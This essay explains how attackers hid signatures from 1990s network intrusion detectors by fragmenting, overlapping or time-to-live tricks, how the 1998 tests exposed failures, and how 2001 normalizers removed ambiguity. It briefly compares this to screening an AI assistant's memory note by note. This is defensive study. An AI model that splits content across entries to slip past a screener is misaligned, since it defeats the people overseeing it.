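# Fragmentation evasion and stream reassembly in network intrusion detection, and what they teach about screening assistant memory

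## How data is split into packets and what an intrusion detection system sees

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) reads copies of the traffic on a network and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Many such systems search for signatures, which are byte patterns that mark known attacks. Long messages travel in several packets, so a pattern in the full message may not appear in any single packet. An attacker can split data this way on purpose, a technique called fragmentation evasion. The defence is reassembly, in which the NIDS puts the pieces back in order before searching them, as the receiving computer does before using them.

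Reassembling split data correctly is difficult. Tests in 1998 found that the intrusion detection systems then on sale did it incorrectly or not at all, and later work traced much of the remaining trouble to differences in how receiving computers treat overlapping pieces. A similar question arises for AI assistants that screen each note separately before storing it in memory. On a network, two protocols split data, each in its own way.

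### Fragments

The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets between hosts, the computers at either end, across networks that differ in the largest packet they can carry. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) gives this difference as the reason for fragmentation. When a packet is too large for the next network on its path, a router cuts it into fragments. Each fragment travels as a separate packet, and the destination host reassembles the original.

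Three header fields make this possible. The identification field holds a number that all fragments of one packet share. The fragment offset gives a fragment's position in the original packet, in units of eight bytes. The More Fragments bit is 1 on every fragment except the last.

Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia reproduces Postel's example of a packet with 452 bytes of data that must be split to fit a limit of 280 bytes per packet. The IP header takes 20 of those 280 bytes, which leaves 260 for data. The data can only be cut at a multiple of eight bytes, so the first fragment carries 256.

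1. The original packet has identification 111, offset 0 and More Fragments 0. It carries data bytes 0 to 451.
2. The first fragment has identification 111, offset 0 and More Fragments 1. It carries bytes 0 to 255.
3. The second fragment has identification 111, offset 32 and More Fragments 0. It carries bytes 256 to 451, since 32 times 8 is 256.
4. The destination host groups fragments that agree in identification, source, destination and protocol. It writes each one into a buffer at eight times its offset, and passes the packet on once no gap remains.

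The order in which fragments arrive does not affect where their bytes go in the packet. The host runs a timer, for which Postel recommended an initial setting of 15 seconds, and discards the packet if it is still incomplete when the timer expires. If two fragments cover the same bytes, Postel's example procedure keeps the copy that arrived more recently, but other programmers made other choices.

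### Segments

IP by itself does not acknowledge packets or resend lost ones. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on top of IP and gives applications a reliable, ordered stream of bytes. The sending host cuts this stream into segments and puts each one in an IP packet. Larger segments mean fewer headers and less processing, but IP may have to fragment the packets that carry them, and an application may have to wait for a segment to fill.

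Eddy, in *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the 2022 text of the standard, calls it a fundamental notion of the design that every byte of data has a sequence number. A segment's header gives the number of its first data byte. The receiver replies with an acknowledgment number, which is the number of the next byte it expects and so confirms everything before it. Suppose host A sends six bytes to host B in three segments, with the starting numbers from Eddy's example of a handshake:

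1. Opening: A sends a SYN ("synchronize") message with sequence number 100. B replies with its own SYN, numbered 300, and acknowledgment 101. A replies with acknowledgment 301. After this three-way handshake each host has the other's starting number.
2. Data: A sends bytes 101–102, then 103–104, then 105–106. The network loses the middle segment.
3. Acknowledgment: B receives 101–102 and acknowledges 103. When 105–106 arrive, B sets them aside and acknowledges 103 again, because byte 103 is still the next one it needs.
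4. Retransmission: A receives no acknowledgment for 103–104 and sends them again. B closes the gap, hands the bytes to the application in order and acknowledges 107.
5. Closing: A sends a FIN message ("no more data") numbered 107, and B acknowledges 108. B sends its own FIN, numbered 301, and A acknowledges 302.

Two details of the TCP standard matter to an outside observer. First, segment boundaries need not match the blocks in which an application writes its data, so a word written in one block may be split across two segments without anyone intending it. Second, a sender may repackage data when it retransmits. In step 4, A could have sent bytes 103–106 as one segment, and B would then have two copies of bytes 105 and 106. Such overlaps occur in legitimate traffic, and the copies agree. The work from 2003 to 2007 on the reassembly rules of individual hosts deals with copies that disagree.

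*Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) uses "chunk" to mean either a fragment or a segment, which is handy when the difference does not matter.

### What the monitor receives

According to *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998), most commercial NIDS of the time captured packets, searched the data in them for particular strings, and reported an attack if they found one. The paper's example is the string "phf" in the web request "GET /cgi-bin/phf?", which marked an attempt to attack a particular program on a web server.

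A NIDS captures packets passively, using a network device in "promiscuous mode" that copies all packets on its stretch of network, whatever their destination. This slows nothing down and can go undetected by the monitored hosts. A monitor that runs on the host can use the operating system to determine exactly what happened there, though it misses low-level network events. A NIDS has only the packets and must predict from them what the host will do.

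The monitor also cannot ask for a packet to be resent. Suppose the network delivers all six bytes from the earlier example to B, but the monitor fails to capture bytes 103–104. B acknowledges 107, so A does not resend them. The acknowledgment shows that the two bytes arrived, but the monitor cannot recover their contents.

In *Bro*, Paxson presented a NIDS that watches a fast network link in real time. He treated packet loss as a serious threat because the missing packets might be exactly the ones that identify an intruder. An attacker can attack the monitor while breaking in, so Paxson rejected the argument that a burst of traffic is unlikely to coincide with a break-in.

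Conversely, the monitor may capture a packet that never takes effect on the host, because the packet's checksum is wrong or the host has run out of memory. The insertion and evasion attacks described in 1998 exploit these two kinds of mismatch.

Unlike a passive monitor, a device in the traffic path, such as a firewall or a filtering router, controls which packets reach the host. If it drops a TCP segment, the host does not get the segment either, so the sender retransmits and the device has a second chance to inspect it. Ptacek and Newsham call a passive monitor inherently "fail-open", meaning that traffic keeps flowing without inspection after the monitor crashes. A good firewall fails closed, cutting the network off when it crashes. This is safer, but it makes operators wary of putting complicated machinery in the path, because everyone loses network access when it fails.

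### One string sent three ways

Suppose the signature is the harmless string "ATTACK", and A sends it to B as bytes 101 to 106. The table compares three searches. The first covers each packet separately, the second joins the data in order of arrival, and the third joins it in order of sequence number, as B does.

| Packets in order of arrival | Each packet alone | Joined as they arrive | Reassembled by sequence number |
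|---|---|---|---|
| "ATTACK" (101) | match | "ATTACK": match | "ATTACK": match |
| "AT" (101), "TA" (103), "CK" (105) | no match | "ATTACK": match | "ATTACK": match |
| "CK" (105), "AT" (101), "TA" (103) | no match | "CKATTA": no match | "ATTACK": match |

B's application reads the same six bytes in every row. The per-packet search fails once the string is split across packets, and improving the search would not help, because no packet contains the whole string. A shorter signature would not work either, because a rule that matches "AT" would also match a lot of ordinary English.

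A developer might mistake the middle search for reassembly because it passes a test with segments in order. But it can fail when segments arrive out of order, either because packets overtook one another or because an attacker sent them that way. The monitor in the last row handles this by using the sequence number in each header to put the bytes in the right place.

IP fragments can hide the same string, though the cuts can fall only at multiples of eight bytes. If the TCP header is the minimum 20 bytes long, "ATTACK" occupies bytes 20 to 25 of the data that IP carries. A cut at byte 24 leaves "ATTA" in the first fragment and "CK" in the second. The second fragment has no TCP header, and so no sequence number. A monitor must therefore reassemble the IP packet before placing its contents in the TCP stream.

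### The packet filters of 1995

Fragments caused problems for packet filters before the NIDS tests of 1998. A packet filter is a set of rules in a router that passes or blocks packets according to their headers. For instance, an administrator might block outside requests to open a TCP connection. These requests have the SYN flag set to 1 and the ACK flag set to 0.

Administrators wrote these rules as if every packet arrived whole. Ziemba, Reed and Traina (1995), in *Security Considerations for IP Fragment Filtering*, explained that filters checked the first fragment, which normally holds the TCP header, and let all later ones through. This works when the filter drops the first fragment, because the destination can then never complete the packet and the remaining fragments do no harm. An older proposal by Mogul had the router remember its decision on the first fragment and apply it to the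 others. That fails when a later fragment arrives before the first, or when some fragments take a parallel path around the router.

Checking only the first fragment opened the way to two attacks.

In the tiny fragment attack, the first fragment carries just eight bytes of TCP header. These hold the port numbers, which identify the service at each end, and the sequence number. The flags, including SYN and ACK, come later in the header, so they travel in the second fragment. The filter checks only the first fragment and may let the packet pass because, without the flags, no blocking rule matches. The host then reassembles the two fragments into a connection request.

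The overlapping fragment attack does not need unusually small fragments. The first fragment contains a complete, harmless header, with SYN at 0 and ACK at 1. The second starts eight bytes in and covers the flags again, now with SYN at 1 and ACK at 0. The filter checks only the first fragment and lets both through. A host that follows Postel's procedure overwrites the earlier data with the later data, which turns the harmless packet into a connection request. If the host keeps the older data, the attacker sends the two fragments in reverse order. Ziemba and colleagues noted that 4.3 BSD Unix was safe because it always kept data from the fragment with the lower offset. No standard required other systems to do the same.

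They proposed dropping any TCP fragment with offset 1. Such a fragment begins eight bytes into the TCP header, and both attacks as described depend on one. They argued that legitimate traffic should never contain one, because that would require both a link with the smallest packet limit that IP allows and an IP header of the maximum 60 bytes.

Nearly six years after the one-line rule was published, Miller (2001) called it elegant in appearance but not robust in *Protection Against a Tiny Fragment Attack*, a Network Working Group memo. The 1995 memo had assumed that if a first fragment held only eight bytes, a fragment at offset 1 must supply the rest of the header. If fragments can overlap, a second fragment at offset 0 can supply it instead. Miller's introduction therefore describes the new attack as a combination of the two old ones. Miller kept the offset rule and added another, under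 which the filter also drops any first fragment too short to hold the header fields it needs.

The filter's problem was still easier than that of a network intrusion detection system (NIDS). The filter checked only the first sixteen bytes of the TCP header, so it could require those bytes to arrive together and ignore the rest. A NIDS searches the whole stream, and a signature can start at any byte and be split at any point. To reassemble the stream correctly, the NIDS needs every piece and its position. Where pieces conflict, it must also determine which one the receiving host will keep.

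## 1998: the tests that showed reassembly was missing or wrong

In January 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham of the security company Secure Networks published tests of four network intrusion detection products. They sent a known web attack past each product in up to 27 ways and noted whether the product raised an alert. No product detected the attack when its packets were sent as IP fragments. They saw these failures as symptoms of a wider problem, which was that even a carefully built monitor often lacks the information to tell what a host will do with a packet.

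### Predicting what a host will do

A NIDS must predict how a host will process each packet, often from a different point on the network. Ptacek and Newsham argued that the packets do not carry enough information for this prediction.

A checksum is a number in a packet's header that lets the receiver detect damaged data. Most hosts discard a packet whose checksum is wrong, but a host with old or faulty software may accept it. To predict which will happen, the monitor needs a record of how every host on the network treats bad checksums. An administrator could in principle compile one. But no record would help when a host discards packets it would normally accept because it has run out of memory or its processor is overloaded, since the monitor can't detect either condition from the packet.

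Timing causes further errors. Each TCP host advertises a window, which is the number of bytes it can currently accept, and discards data beyond that limit. The monitor and the host apply a change in the window at slightly different moments, so a packet that arrives in between may be within the limit for only one of them.

To fix this, the monitor could hold each piece of data until the host acknowledges it and only then search it, but it still might not know which data the host kept. Suppose A sends byte 103 twice, once as "T" and once as "X", in two segments with the same sequence number and length, whose headers differ only in the checksum. B acknowledges 104 whichever copy it keeps, so the acknowledgment shows that B has a byte 103 but not whether it is "T" or "X". A lesser problem is that one acknowledgment can cover several segments, which makes the bookkeeping awkward.

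### Insertion and evasion

Ptacek and Newsham named the two ways a prediction can go wrong. Insertion occurs when the NIDS accepts data that the host rejects or replaces. Evasion occurs when the host accepts data that the NIDS rejects or replaces. An attacker can use either to avoid detection, so "evasion" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English.

Insertion and evasion can both defeat the "phf" signature. The attacker wants the web server to receive "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" and sends it in many small packets. For insertion, the attacker adds packets that only the monitor accepts. In the paper's example, the monitor then reads "GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetecttthisforme?", which does not contain "phf". The server rejects the added packets and still receives the original request. For evasion, the attacker puts some of the letters in packets that only the server accepts, and the monitor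 reads "GET /gin/f".

| | Host accepts the packet | Host rejects the packet |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts it | agreement | insertion |
| Monitor rejects it | evasion | agreement |

Making the monitor stricter prevents some insertions but can create evasions. A stricter monitor rejects more packets, which moves them from the top row of the table to the bottom row. This turns an insertion into an agreement if the host also rejects the packet, but turns an agreement into an evasion if the host accepts it. Ptacek and Newsham considered evasion more damaging than insertion, because an attacker can conduct an entire session in packets that the monitor ignores.

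The TCP standard, for example, requires hosts to accept data in a SYN packet, but the rule is obscure and some programmers may have got it wrong. No single setting is right for a network that has both kinds of host, because a monitor that ignores such data is open to evasion on every host that follows the standard, and one that accepts it is open to insertion on every host that does not.

Ptacek and Newsham conceded that attackers can seldom add or hide single letters at will. Most real attacks of this kind disrupt reassembly. An inserted packet can overwrite data the monitor has already stored, or use up sequence numbers so that the monitor treats later genuine packets as out of sequence.

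### The information that packets leave out

Ptacek and Newsham looked for candidate attacks by searching the source code of 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, for every point where it discards an incoming packet. For FreeBSD 2.2, a system built on 4.4BSD, they listed 11 such points in the main IP routine and 31 in the main TCP routine. A monitor that skips the check at one of these points accepts packets that the host drops.

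Many of the resulting problems are ordinary bugs. If a monitor does not verify checksums, its developers can add the check. Other problems persist in a monitor without bugs, because the right answer depends on something outside the packet. Ptacek and Newsham call these cases ambiguous, and they listed nine:

| Information needed | What the monitor cannot determine without it |
|---|---|
| Network topology | whether the packet's time-to-live is enough to reach the host |
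| Network topology | whether the packet is too large for a later link |
| Host configuration | whether the host drops source-routed packets |
| Host operating system | when the host discards an incomplete set of fragments |
| Host operating system | which data the host keeps when fragments overlap |
| Host operating system | whether the host accepts segments with certain TCP options |
| Host operating system | whether the host drops segments with old timestamps |
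| Host operating system | which data the host keeps when TCP segments conflict |
| Host operating system | whether the host checks the sequence number of a reset message |

The time-to-live field limits how far a packet can travel. Each router lowers it by one and drops the packet when it runs out. Suppose there are five routers between the attacker A and the host B, and the monitor captures traffic just after the third. A packet that starts with a time-to-live of 4 passes the monitor and is gone after the fourth router. This is enough to hide the string "ATTACK":

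1. A sends "AT" as bytes 101–102 with a normal time-to-live. The monitor and B both receive it.
2. A sends "X" as byte 103 with a time-to-live of 4. Only the monitor receives it.
3. A sends "T" as byte 103 with a normal time-to-live. Both receive it.
4. A sends "ACK" as bytes 104–106 with a normal time-to-live. Both receive it.

B reads "ATTACK". A monitor that keeps the older of two conflicting copies reads "ATXACK". If the monitor keeps the newer copy instead, A can get the same result by swapping steps 2 and 3. The monitor needs the number of routers between itself and B, because a better reassembly policy cannot solve this.

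An attacker can also use packet size to send the monitor data that the host never receives. A sender can set a "Don't Fragment" flag, which makes routers drop any packet too large for the next link. If the monitor's link accepts larger packets than the host's, a flagged packet sized between the two limits reaches the monitor but not the host.

Source routing lets a sender specify the routers a packet must pass through. Because it has security risks, many operating systems let administrators turn it off. Two hosts with identical software can treat the same packet differently, so the monitor needs each host's settings.

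The remaining six ambiguities depend on the operating system. One is the timeout for incomplete sets of fragments. If the monitor discards a set before the host does, an attacker can wait and then send the last fragment, which completes the packet only on the host. If the monitor keeps the set longer than the host, it may complete a packet that the host has already discarded. Another is the handling of timestamps. Some hosts drop TCP segments whose timestamps are too old, so the monitor needs to account for whether a host does this and at what age. Operating systems also handle overlapping data differently. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while 4.4BSD sometimes kept the newer. Researchers mapped this difference in detail from 2003.

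### Paxson's account

Paxson presented *Bro* at a USENIX security conference in the same month, and he too believed that nobody had published the attacks he described. Ptacek and Newsham noted in a footnote that his paper covered several of their attacks. They credited him with the time-to-live and packet-size cases, and added that he had found many attacks they had missed. The two projects had some contact by the end, since Ptacek and Newsham also thanked Paxson for his input. Still, Paxson arrived at much the same list while building a monitor for a working laboratory as Ptacek and Newsham did while trying to fool other people's monitors.

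The missing information would be hard to collect on a network like Paxson's. His monitor covered several thousand hosts of many types, run by many different administrators, on a link that carried about 20 gigabytes a day. He valued network monitoring because it required no changes to those hosts. A monitor that depended on each host's exact software and settings would lose part of that advantage, because someone would have to keep records of them up to date.

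He also wrote that the monitor's designer should assume the attacker will eventually have full knowledge of its techniques and access to its source code, so a design that relies on secrecy will fail. Paxson made one favourable assumption, that an attacker controls at most one end of a connection. The other end then behaves honestly, and its replies are evidence of what happened. He argued that this assumption gives up almost nothing, because two compromised hosts could hide their communication so well that a monitor would have little chance of detecting it anyway.

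*Bro* also gives an example in which the monitor reassembles the stream correctly but misreads it. An attacker sends a file server "USER nice", a zero byte, and then "USER root". Depending on how it is written, the server may treat this as two commands. Many programs use a zero byte to mark the end of a piece of text, and a monitor written that way stops after "USER nice" and misses "USER root". Paxson avoided the problem by storing the length of each string separately. The argument about prediction therefore extends beyond packets, because the monitor must also interpret the reassembled bytes as the receiving application does.

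### Opening and closing a connection

To follow a TCP connection, a monitor must keep state, mainly the sequence numbers it expects next. If these stop matching the real ones, the monitor discards genuine data as out of range. Ptacek and Newsham call such a monitor "desynchronized", and they found ways to cause this both when a connection opens and when it closes.

A monitor that starts recording only after capturing the full three-way handshake misses every connection whose handshake it failed to capture, including those already open when the monitor started. A monitor can instead take its sequence numbers from the first data packets it captures, but an attacker can exploit this by sending fake data with random sequence numbers before opening the real connection.

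The monitor could correct itself by resetting its record of the connection whenever it captures a SYN. But an attacker could then trigger a reset by sending a stray SYN in the middle of a connection, which the host would ignore. Ptacek and Newsham preferred to rely on the server's reply to the SYN, which an outside attacker has trouble forging if the network blocks incoming packets with internal source addresses. The attacker can still forge a reply that makes her own machine look like the server.

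It is also hard for a monitor to tell when a connection has closed. A host can end a connection abruptly with a reset message, which the other side does not acknowledge. Hosts should ignore a reset with the wrong sequence number, but some do not check. If the monitor accepts a reset that the host ignores, it stops watching a live connection. If it ignores a reset that the host accepts, it keeps the old sequence numbers, so an attacker can reconnect from the same port with different numbers and the monitor will reject the new connection's data.

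A monitor could instead drop connections that have been silent for some time, but an attacker can then wait between packets until the monitor discards its state. Ptacek and Newsham named this attack "Sneakers", after the film. No timeout is always long enough, because a TCP connection can stay silent indefinitely. The monitor also cannot keep state for every connection indefinitely, because an attacker could open connections until its memory ran out. This problem shaped the designs of 2005 to 2008.

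### Overloading the monitor

An attacker can also skip these tricks and simply overload a passive monitor, because it fails open. A NIDS must imitate all the hosts it watches, while each host needs to process only its own packets, so the NIDS will usually run out of resources first.

An attacker can waste a monitor's processing time with little effort by sending IP fragments. Many systems kept a packet's fragments in a simple ordered list and searched it from the start whenever another fragment arrived. A maximum-size packet cut into eight-byte fragments produces about 8,000 of them. If the system has to search past all the earlier fragments each time, it makes more than 30 million comparisons. The same packet in ordinary 1,480-byte fragments needs about 1,000 comparisons.

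Some products could respond to an alert by ordering a router to block the apparent source, and this was a major feature of NetRanger. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker can forge packets that look like an attack from an important machine, such as the server that translates names into network addresses. The product then cuts the network off from that server. Automatic blocking therefore lets a monitor's mistake interrupt everyone's work, a risk that a passive monitor otherwise avoids. Ptacek and Newsham advised operators not to let their systems react automatically to arbitrary attacks.

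### The 27 tests

The test network was a quiet Ethernet segment with three machines. One ran scripts that generated the packets, one ran the intrusion detection product, and one was the target of all the packets. The target ran FreeBSD 2.2 and a small program that accepted web connections and printed whatever data TCP delivered to it.

The target acted as a control. Its printout showed whether the string "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" had arrived, so Ptacek and Newsham could compare that result with the product's alerts. They chose this string because all four products had a signature for it. Most of the products came without source code, so the researchers treated each as a black box and judged it by its alerts.

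In 20 of the tests, the target received the full string, so the product should have raised an alert. In six, the target did not receive the full string, for example because the packets had bad checksums, so the product should not have raised an alert. A false alert in one of these six matters because it shows that the product accepts packets that the target rejects, which is enough for an insertion attack. In the remaining test, Ptacek and Newsham simulated the target's disconnection from the network to find out whether the product waited for acknowledgments.

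Two baseline tests checked that each product was working. One sent the string in a single segment and the other sent it one character at a time, in order. All four products passed both, so they could at least join segments that arrived in sequence. When a product missed the string in a later test, Ptacek and Newsham restarted it, repeated the test several times and ran the baseline again.

Seven tests used IP fragments:

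- the string in eight-byte fragments, in order
- the string in 24-byte fragments, in order
- eight-byte fragments with one out of order
- eight-byte fragments with one sent twice
- eight-byte fragments in a scrambled order, with one sent twice
- eight-byte fragments with the last one sent first
- fragments that spelled "SNI" in place of "GET", plus an overlapping fragment that changed it back on the target

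RealSecure, SessionWall-3 and NFR raised no alert in any of the seven tests. Ptacek and Newsham ran all but the overlap test on NetRanger, and it raised no alert in those six either.

These results are strong evidence only about basic reassembly. Each product failed the easiest case, with fragments in order and no overlap, so it was bound to fail the harder tests too. In particular, the overlap test doesn't show which copy of the overlapping data a product would have kept, because no product could reassemble even fragments that didn't overlap.

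NFR, from the company Network Flight Recorder, failed for a different reason. It was the only one of the four products that came with source code, so Ptacek and Newsham could test part of it separately. They sent a fragmented packet of UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP that sends each message on its own, and NFR reassembled it correctly. But when they sent a TCP stream in fragmented packets, NFR could not match a pattern in it, a failure that testing only the reassembly code would have missed.

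Ptacek and Newsham described the other three products as completely unable to handle fragmented packets. The NFR case is also a reason for some caution about that description, because a missing alert could mean either that a product has no reassembly code or that it never searches the data it reassembles. The difference hardly matters to the operator, since the attack goes unnoticed either way.

### Results outside fragmentation

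The products differed more in the tests without fragments. The table shows results on which the paper's own results table and text agree.

| Test | Correct response | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad IP checksums | no alert | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| Bad TCP checksums | no alert | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| ACK flag missing from data segments | no alert | wrong | not run | correct | wrong |
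| String inside the first SYN packet | alert | correct | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Fake data before the connection opens | alert | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
| Stray SYN packets during the connection | alert | correct | not run | wrong | wrong |

SessionWall-3 was the strictest of the four systems. It verified both checksums and recorded nothing without a handshake, so it handled all three kinds of invalid packet correctly. But it missed the string in the SYN packet. RealSecure and NFR, which accepted all three kinds of invalid packet, both detected that string. This pattern fits the argument about strictness, but it is based on only a handful of tests, and SessionWall-3 was still vulnerable to stray SYN packets despite being strict.

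RealSecure also had a weakness in the feature that let administrators replay a connection as it happened. The replay did not check sequence numbers and showed packets in the order they arrived, even if that order was wrong. The part of the product that searched for signatures did make some checks on TCP packets, so the two parts could produce different versions of the same connection. An attacker could fill the replay with garbage, and an administrator who used it to investigate an alert would then read text that no host had received.

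Results for duplicate and overlapping TCP segments are harder to use because the text of Ptacek and Newsham conflicts with its results table. According to the text, RealSecure never detected the string when several segments had the same sequence number, and each of the other three products also mishandled duplicate or overlapping segments in some way. In the table, all four products pass all three of these tests (numbers 3 to 5 in the definitions). The PDF copy has the same conflict, so it is not an error specific to the web version.

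The most likely explanation is that they renumbered the tests without reordering the table. The text cites test 8 for duplicate segments with different contents, which the definitions list as test 4. If rows 7, 8 and 9 hold the results of tests 3, 4 and 5, the text and the table agree for all four products. The PDF also marks test 2 as the one that should produce no alert, but in the definitions, that is test 6. The renumbering is only an inference, but without it the paper does not establish how any one product handled overlapping segments.

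### How far the results reach

Ptacek and Newsham asked readers not to treat the number of failed tests as a score. One missing feature could make a system fail a whole group of tests, as happened with the fragment tests, while a serious flaw elsewhere might cause only one failure. They also designed the suite to illustrate their argument, and called it "by no means complete".

NetRanger ran only on its own expensive hardware, so they tested it once, over the internet, at an organization that already used it. They wrote many of the tests after that session, and they never ran seven of the 27 on NetRanger. NFR was a beta version of a general monitoring engine that users could program, and its makers did not sell it as a finished intrusion detection system. All the results describe versions from early 1998 or before, so they don't show how good later releases were.

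The choice of target also matters, because a response counted as correct if it matched FreeBSD 2.2. Almost any host would have handled bad checksums the same way, but a Windows NT target could have reversed the correct answer for overlaps. A product that failed an overlap test might have been correctly following another operating system's rules.

In the paper's abstract, Ptacek and Newsham describe all four products as vulnerable to each of the attacks, including denial of service. But they did not try to exhaust a product's memory or processor in any of the 27 tests, and the network was idle throughout. They argue persuasively that monitors are easy to overload, but they base this on how monitors work rather than on measurements.

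None of these qualifications affects the finding on fragments. Fragmentation had been part of IP since 1981, and four popular products failed the simplest fragment test, which involved no ambiguity. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that the vendors had not tested their products adequately. InternetNews' *Report Uncovers Flaws in Network Intrusion Detection* quotes Ptacek as calling the whole field "an immature technology" that organizations should not rely on in critical settings.

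Better testing could fix the bugs but not the ambiguities. For those, Ptacek and Newsham suggested that a monitor could at least report abnormal traffic. Overlapping chunks are uncommon, and a connection made up entirely of overlapping segments is almost certainly an attack, so the monitor can raise an alert without working out what the host received. They did not consider this enough, because the operator learns that someone is attacking a host but not how. To recover the actual data, the monitor would need a second source of information about the network and its hosts. In 2001, other researchers pursued the alternative of rewriting the traffic on its way to the host so that the host could interpret it in only one way.

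## 2001: rewriting traffic so that one reading remains

A passive monitor that captures two conflicting copies of a byte cannot determine which one the host will keep. A device in the traffic path can remove the conflict by changing one copy to match the other before the host receives both. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed such a device in *Network Intrusion Detection* and called it a normalizer. It forwards packets into a site and rewrites or drops those that the monitor and the host might interpret differently. They also wrote a working version called norm.

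The normalizer sits between the internet and the monitor and cleans up traffic before the monitor reads it. A firewall occupies a similar position but controls which services outsiders can reach. A normalizer leaves those services open and makes sure that the monitor can interpret what outsiders send to them. One machine can do both jobs. For an assistant's memory, the comparable step would be to restrict the form of stored entries.

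Handley and colleagues acknowledged that others had invented the idea at the same time and called it a "protocol scrubber". The scrubber's designers concentrated on conflicting TCP retransmissions. Handley and colleagues tried to find every ambiguity in the protocols and considered how an attacker might target the normalizer itself.

### Why the monitor cannot resolve the ambiguity alone

Handley and colleagues considered three alternatives to altering the traffic. A site could run intrusion detection on every host, but it would lose the main advantage of network monitoring, that a few monitors can cheaply cover the whole site. It could instead give the monitor a database of its hosts and network, an approach that researchers developed from 2003 onward. But even with a complete database, the monitor would need a model of every operating system and application in it. An attacker has an easier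 task because she can probe a single victim to learn how it behaves.

The third option, called bifurcating analysis, was for the monitor to follow every possible interpretation at once. This works when the number of interpretations stays small. At the start of a remote login, for instance, either backspace or delete erases the last letter typed. The monitor can keep two versions of the text, and one of them will be right however long the user types. Conflicting TCP data is harder because each conflict can double the number of versions. Two choices at each of four positions give 16 possible texts, and ten positions give 1,024.

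A monitor could instead raise an alert whenever it finds conflicting copies, a stopgap that Ptacek and Newsham had suggested. Handley and colleagues objected that faulty hosts also produce conflicting copies in harmless traffic. These oddities, which Paxson had called "crud", would cause false alarms.

### Reassembling fragments before forwarding them

The normalizer keeps hosts from resolving overlapping fragments in different ways by holding the fragments until it has the whole packet, then assembling it and forwarding the result. If the packet is too large for the internal network, the normalizer splits it into new fragments that don't overlap.

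The normalizer must store every fragment of each incomplete packet, so an attacker can fill its memory. Normalizing fragments does little harm to legitimate traffic. Routers are allowed to reassemble packets, though they normally don't, and the host ends up with the same data. If two fragments cover the same position with different contents, the packet was already faulty, so dropping one fragment or the whole packet does no further harm.

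### Raising a low time-to-live

In the time-to-live attack on the string "ATTACK", the packet with the false "X" reaches the monitor with a time-to-live of 1, so the next router drops it. Suppose a normalizer is just before the monitor, and the administrator has set a minimum time-to-live of 5, which is more than the longest path inside the site. The normalizer raises the packet's time-to-live to 5, and "X" reaches B.

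This takes almost no memory because the normalizer stores one number for the whole site and nothing about individual packets. The alternatives need more memory. A monitor could measure the distance to every host, but routes change, and an attacker may be able to trigger a change. It could also watch for the messages routers send when a packet expires, but routers usually limit how many they send.

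Traceroute, a diagnostic program that finds the routers on a path, is affected most. It sends packets with a time-to-live of 1, then 2, then 3, and each router that drops one sends back a message identifying itself. No such packet expires behind the normalizer, so an outsider's traceroute cannot find the internal routers. Some programs find the nearest member of a group by gradually increasing the time-to-live, and every internal host would appear to them to be right behind the normalizer.

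Restoring the time-to-live field can also endanger the network itself. The field exists partly to stop packets from circulating forever when misconfigured routers form a loop. If the loop passes through the normalizer, each pass restores the value and the packets never expire. Handley and colleagues therefore considered the change dangerous wherever such a loop is possible.

### Making retransmissions agree with the original

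Raising the time-to-live still leaves an ambiguity, because B now receives both "X" and "T" as byte 103 and may keep either. The normalizer therefore stores the data it forwards until B acknowledges it. If a later segment carries different data for the same sequence numbers, the normalizer replaces that data with the stored copy and corrects the checksum. Here it changes "T" to "X", so B and the monitor both read "ATXACK". The monitor raises no alert, but the attack fails because B never receives "ATTACK". If A sends "T" first, both read "ATTACK" and the monitor detects it.

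In Handley and colleagues' example, an attacker sends two different letters for each of four positions and sets the time-to-live so that only one of each pair reaches the host. The host reads "root", while the monitor captures all eight letters and cannot determine which word the host received. With a normalizer, both read "noct", the word that the first copies spell. The retransmission rule would be enough here even without a higher time-to-live, because both copies for each position now match and either can expire without changing the word. The time-to-live rule is still useful for packets that have no second copy, such as a reset message that expires before it reaches the host.

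The normalizer's main drawback is the memory it needs, since it must hold all the unacknowledged data of every connection. It does not harm standard TCP traffic, because a correct sender never changes the data when it retransmits. Some researchers have since designed variants of TCP for live media that deliberately send new data under an old sequence number when the original would arrive too late to be useful. The normalizer would replace the new data with the old.

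### Walking through the header

Handley and colleagues looked for other ambiguities by going through each protocol's header one field at a time. For each field, they considered the possible values and their meaning, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normalizer could do about it, and how that would affect legitimate traffic.

The IP header, for example, has one bit that must be zero. If a sender sets it to 1, some systems may drop the packet and others may accept it. The normalizer could drop the packet for breaking the standard, but Handley and colleagues preferred to set the bit back to zero. That way, if a later standard gives the bit a meaning, connections through the normalizer will still work, though without the new feature.

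They applied the same treatment to fields with no known attack. For example, they recommended zeroing the padding bytes that can end the header, which receivers ignore, even though they could not think of a useful way to manipulate them. They reasoned that they might have overlooked an attack, and that removing a sender's freedom to vary a field also blocks attacks nobody has thought of.

They listed 73 normalizations, of which 24 were for IP, 38 for TCP, 2 for UDP and 9 for ICMP, the protocol that carries error and diagnostic messages. In 2001 norm performed 54 of them. The others were still untested or unwritten. The list includes a response to each of the nine ambiguities that Ptacek and Newsham had described:

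| Ambiguity from 1998 | Normalization | In norm in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the time-to-live enough to reach the host? | raise it to a minimum | yes |
| Is the packet too large for a later link? | clear the Don't Fragment flag | yes |
| Does the host drop source-routed packets? | remove IP options | not yet |
| When does the host discard incomplete fragments? | reassemble before forwarding | yes |
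| Which overlapping fragment data does the host keep? | reassemble before forwarding | yes |
| Does the host accept certain TCP options? | remove doubtful options | partly |
| Does the host drop segments with old timestamps? | drop them first | not yet |
| Which conflicting TCP data does the host keep? | enforce the first version | yes |
| Does the host check a reset's sequence number? | drop invalid resets, and confirm that the host accepted the others | second part only |

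Handley and colleagues illustrated a limit of the method with TCP's urgent pointer, which marks a byte as urgent. If a sender transmits "robot" with the pointer at "b", the application receives either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting it chooses. Both readings are valid, so the normalizer cannot correct the packet without knowing the setting. In every protocol they knew of, the setting stays the same for the whole connection, so the monitor has only two readings to follow. They did not attempt to normalize application data, because a network device cannot know the state of every program on every host.

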